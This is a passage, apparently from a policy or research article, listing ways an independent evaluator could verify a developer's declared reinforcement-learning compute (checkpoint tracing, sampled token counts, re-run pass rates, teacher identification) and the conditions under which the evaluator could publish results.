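- The number of RL runs, by tracing the released model back through its checkpoints to the base model. This would reveal an omitted earlier run.
- The token count, by adding up a sample of steps. For Example-3, 50 steps spread evenly through the run would contain 400,000 rollouts. The sample has to cover the whole run because rollouts tend to grow longer.
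- The pass rates, by running saved checkpoints on the held-out problems with the same length limit.
- The teachers, by checking which models wrote the fine-tuning data.
- The division between rollouts and customer service, by matching inference jobs to the RL runs that used their output.

An evaluator inside one company would still have trouble checking anything supplied by another. If the teacher model belongs to a competitor, the evaluator can count the tokens it generated but can't see how much RL went into training it. The evaluator also needs permission to report the result. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and for no payment to depend on their findings. Under those conditions, an evaluator could publish a short statement that the declared RL compute is correct to within its stated error range, without the developer having to reveal its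 prompts, rollout lengths or rewards to competitors.
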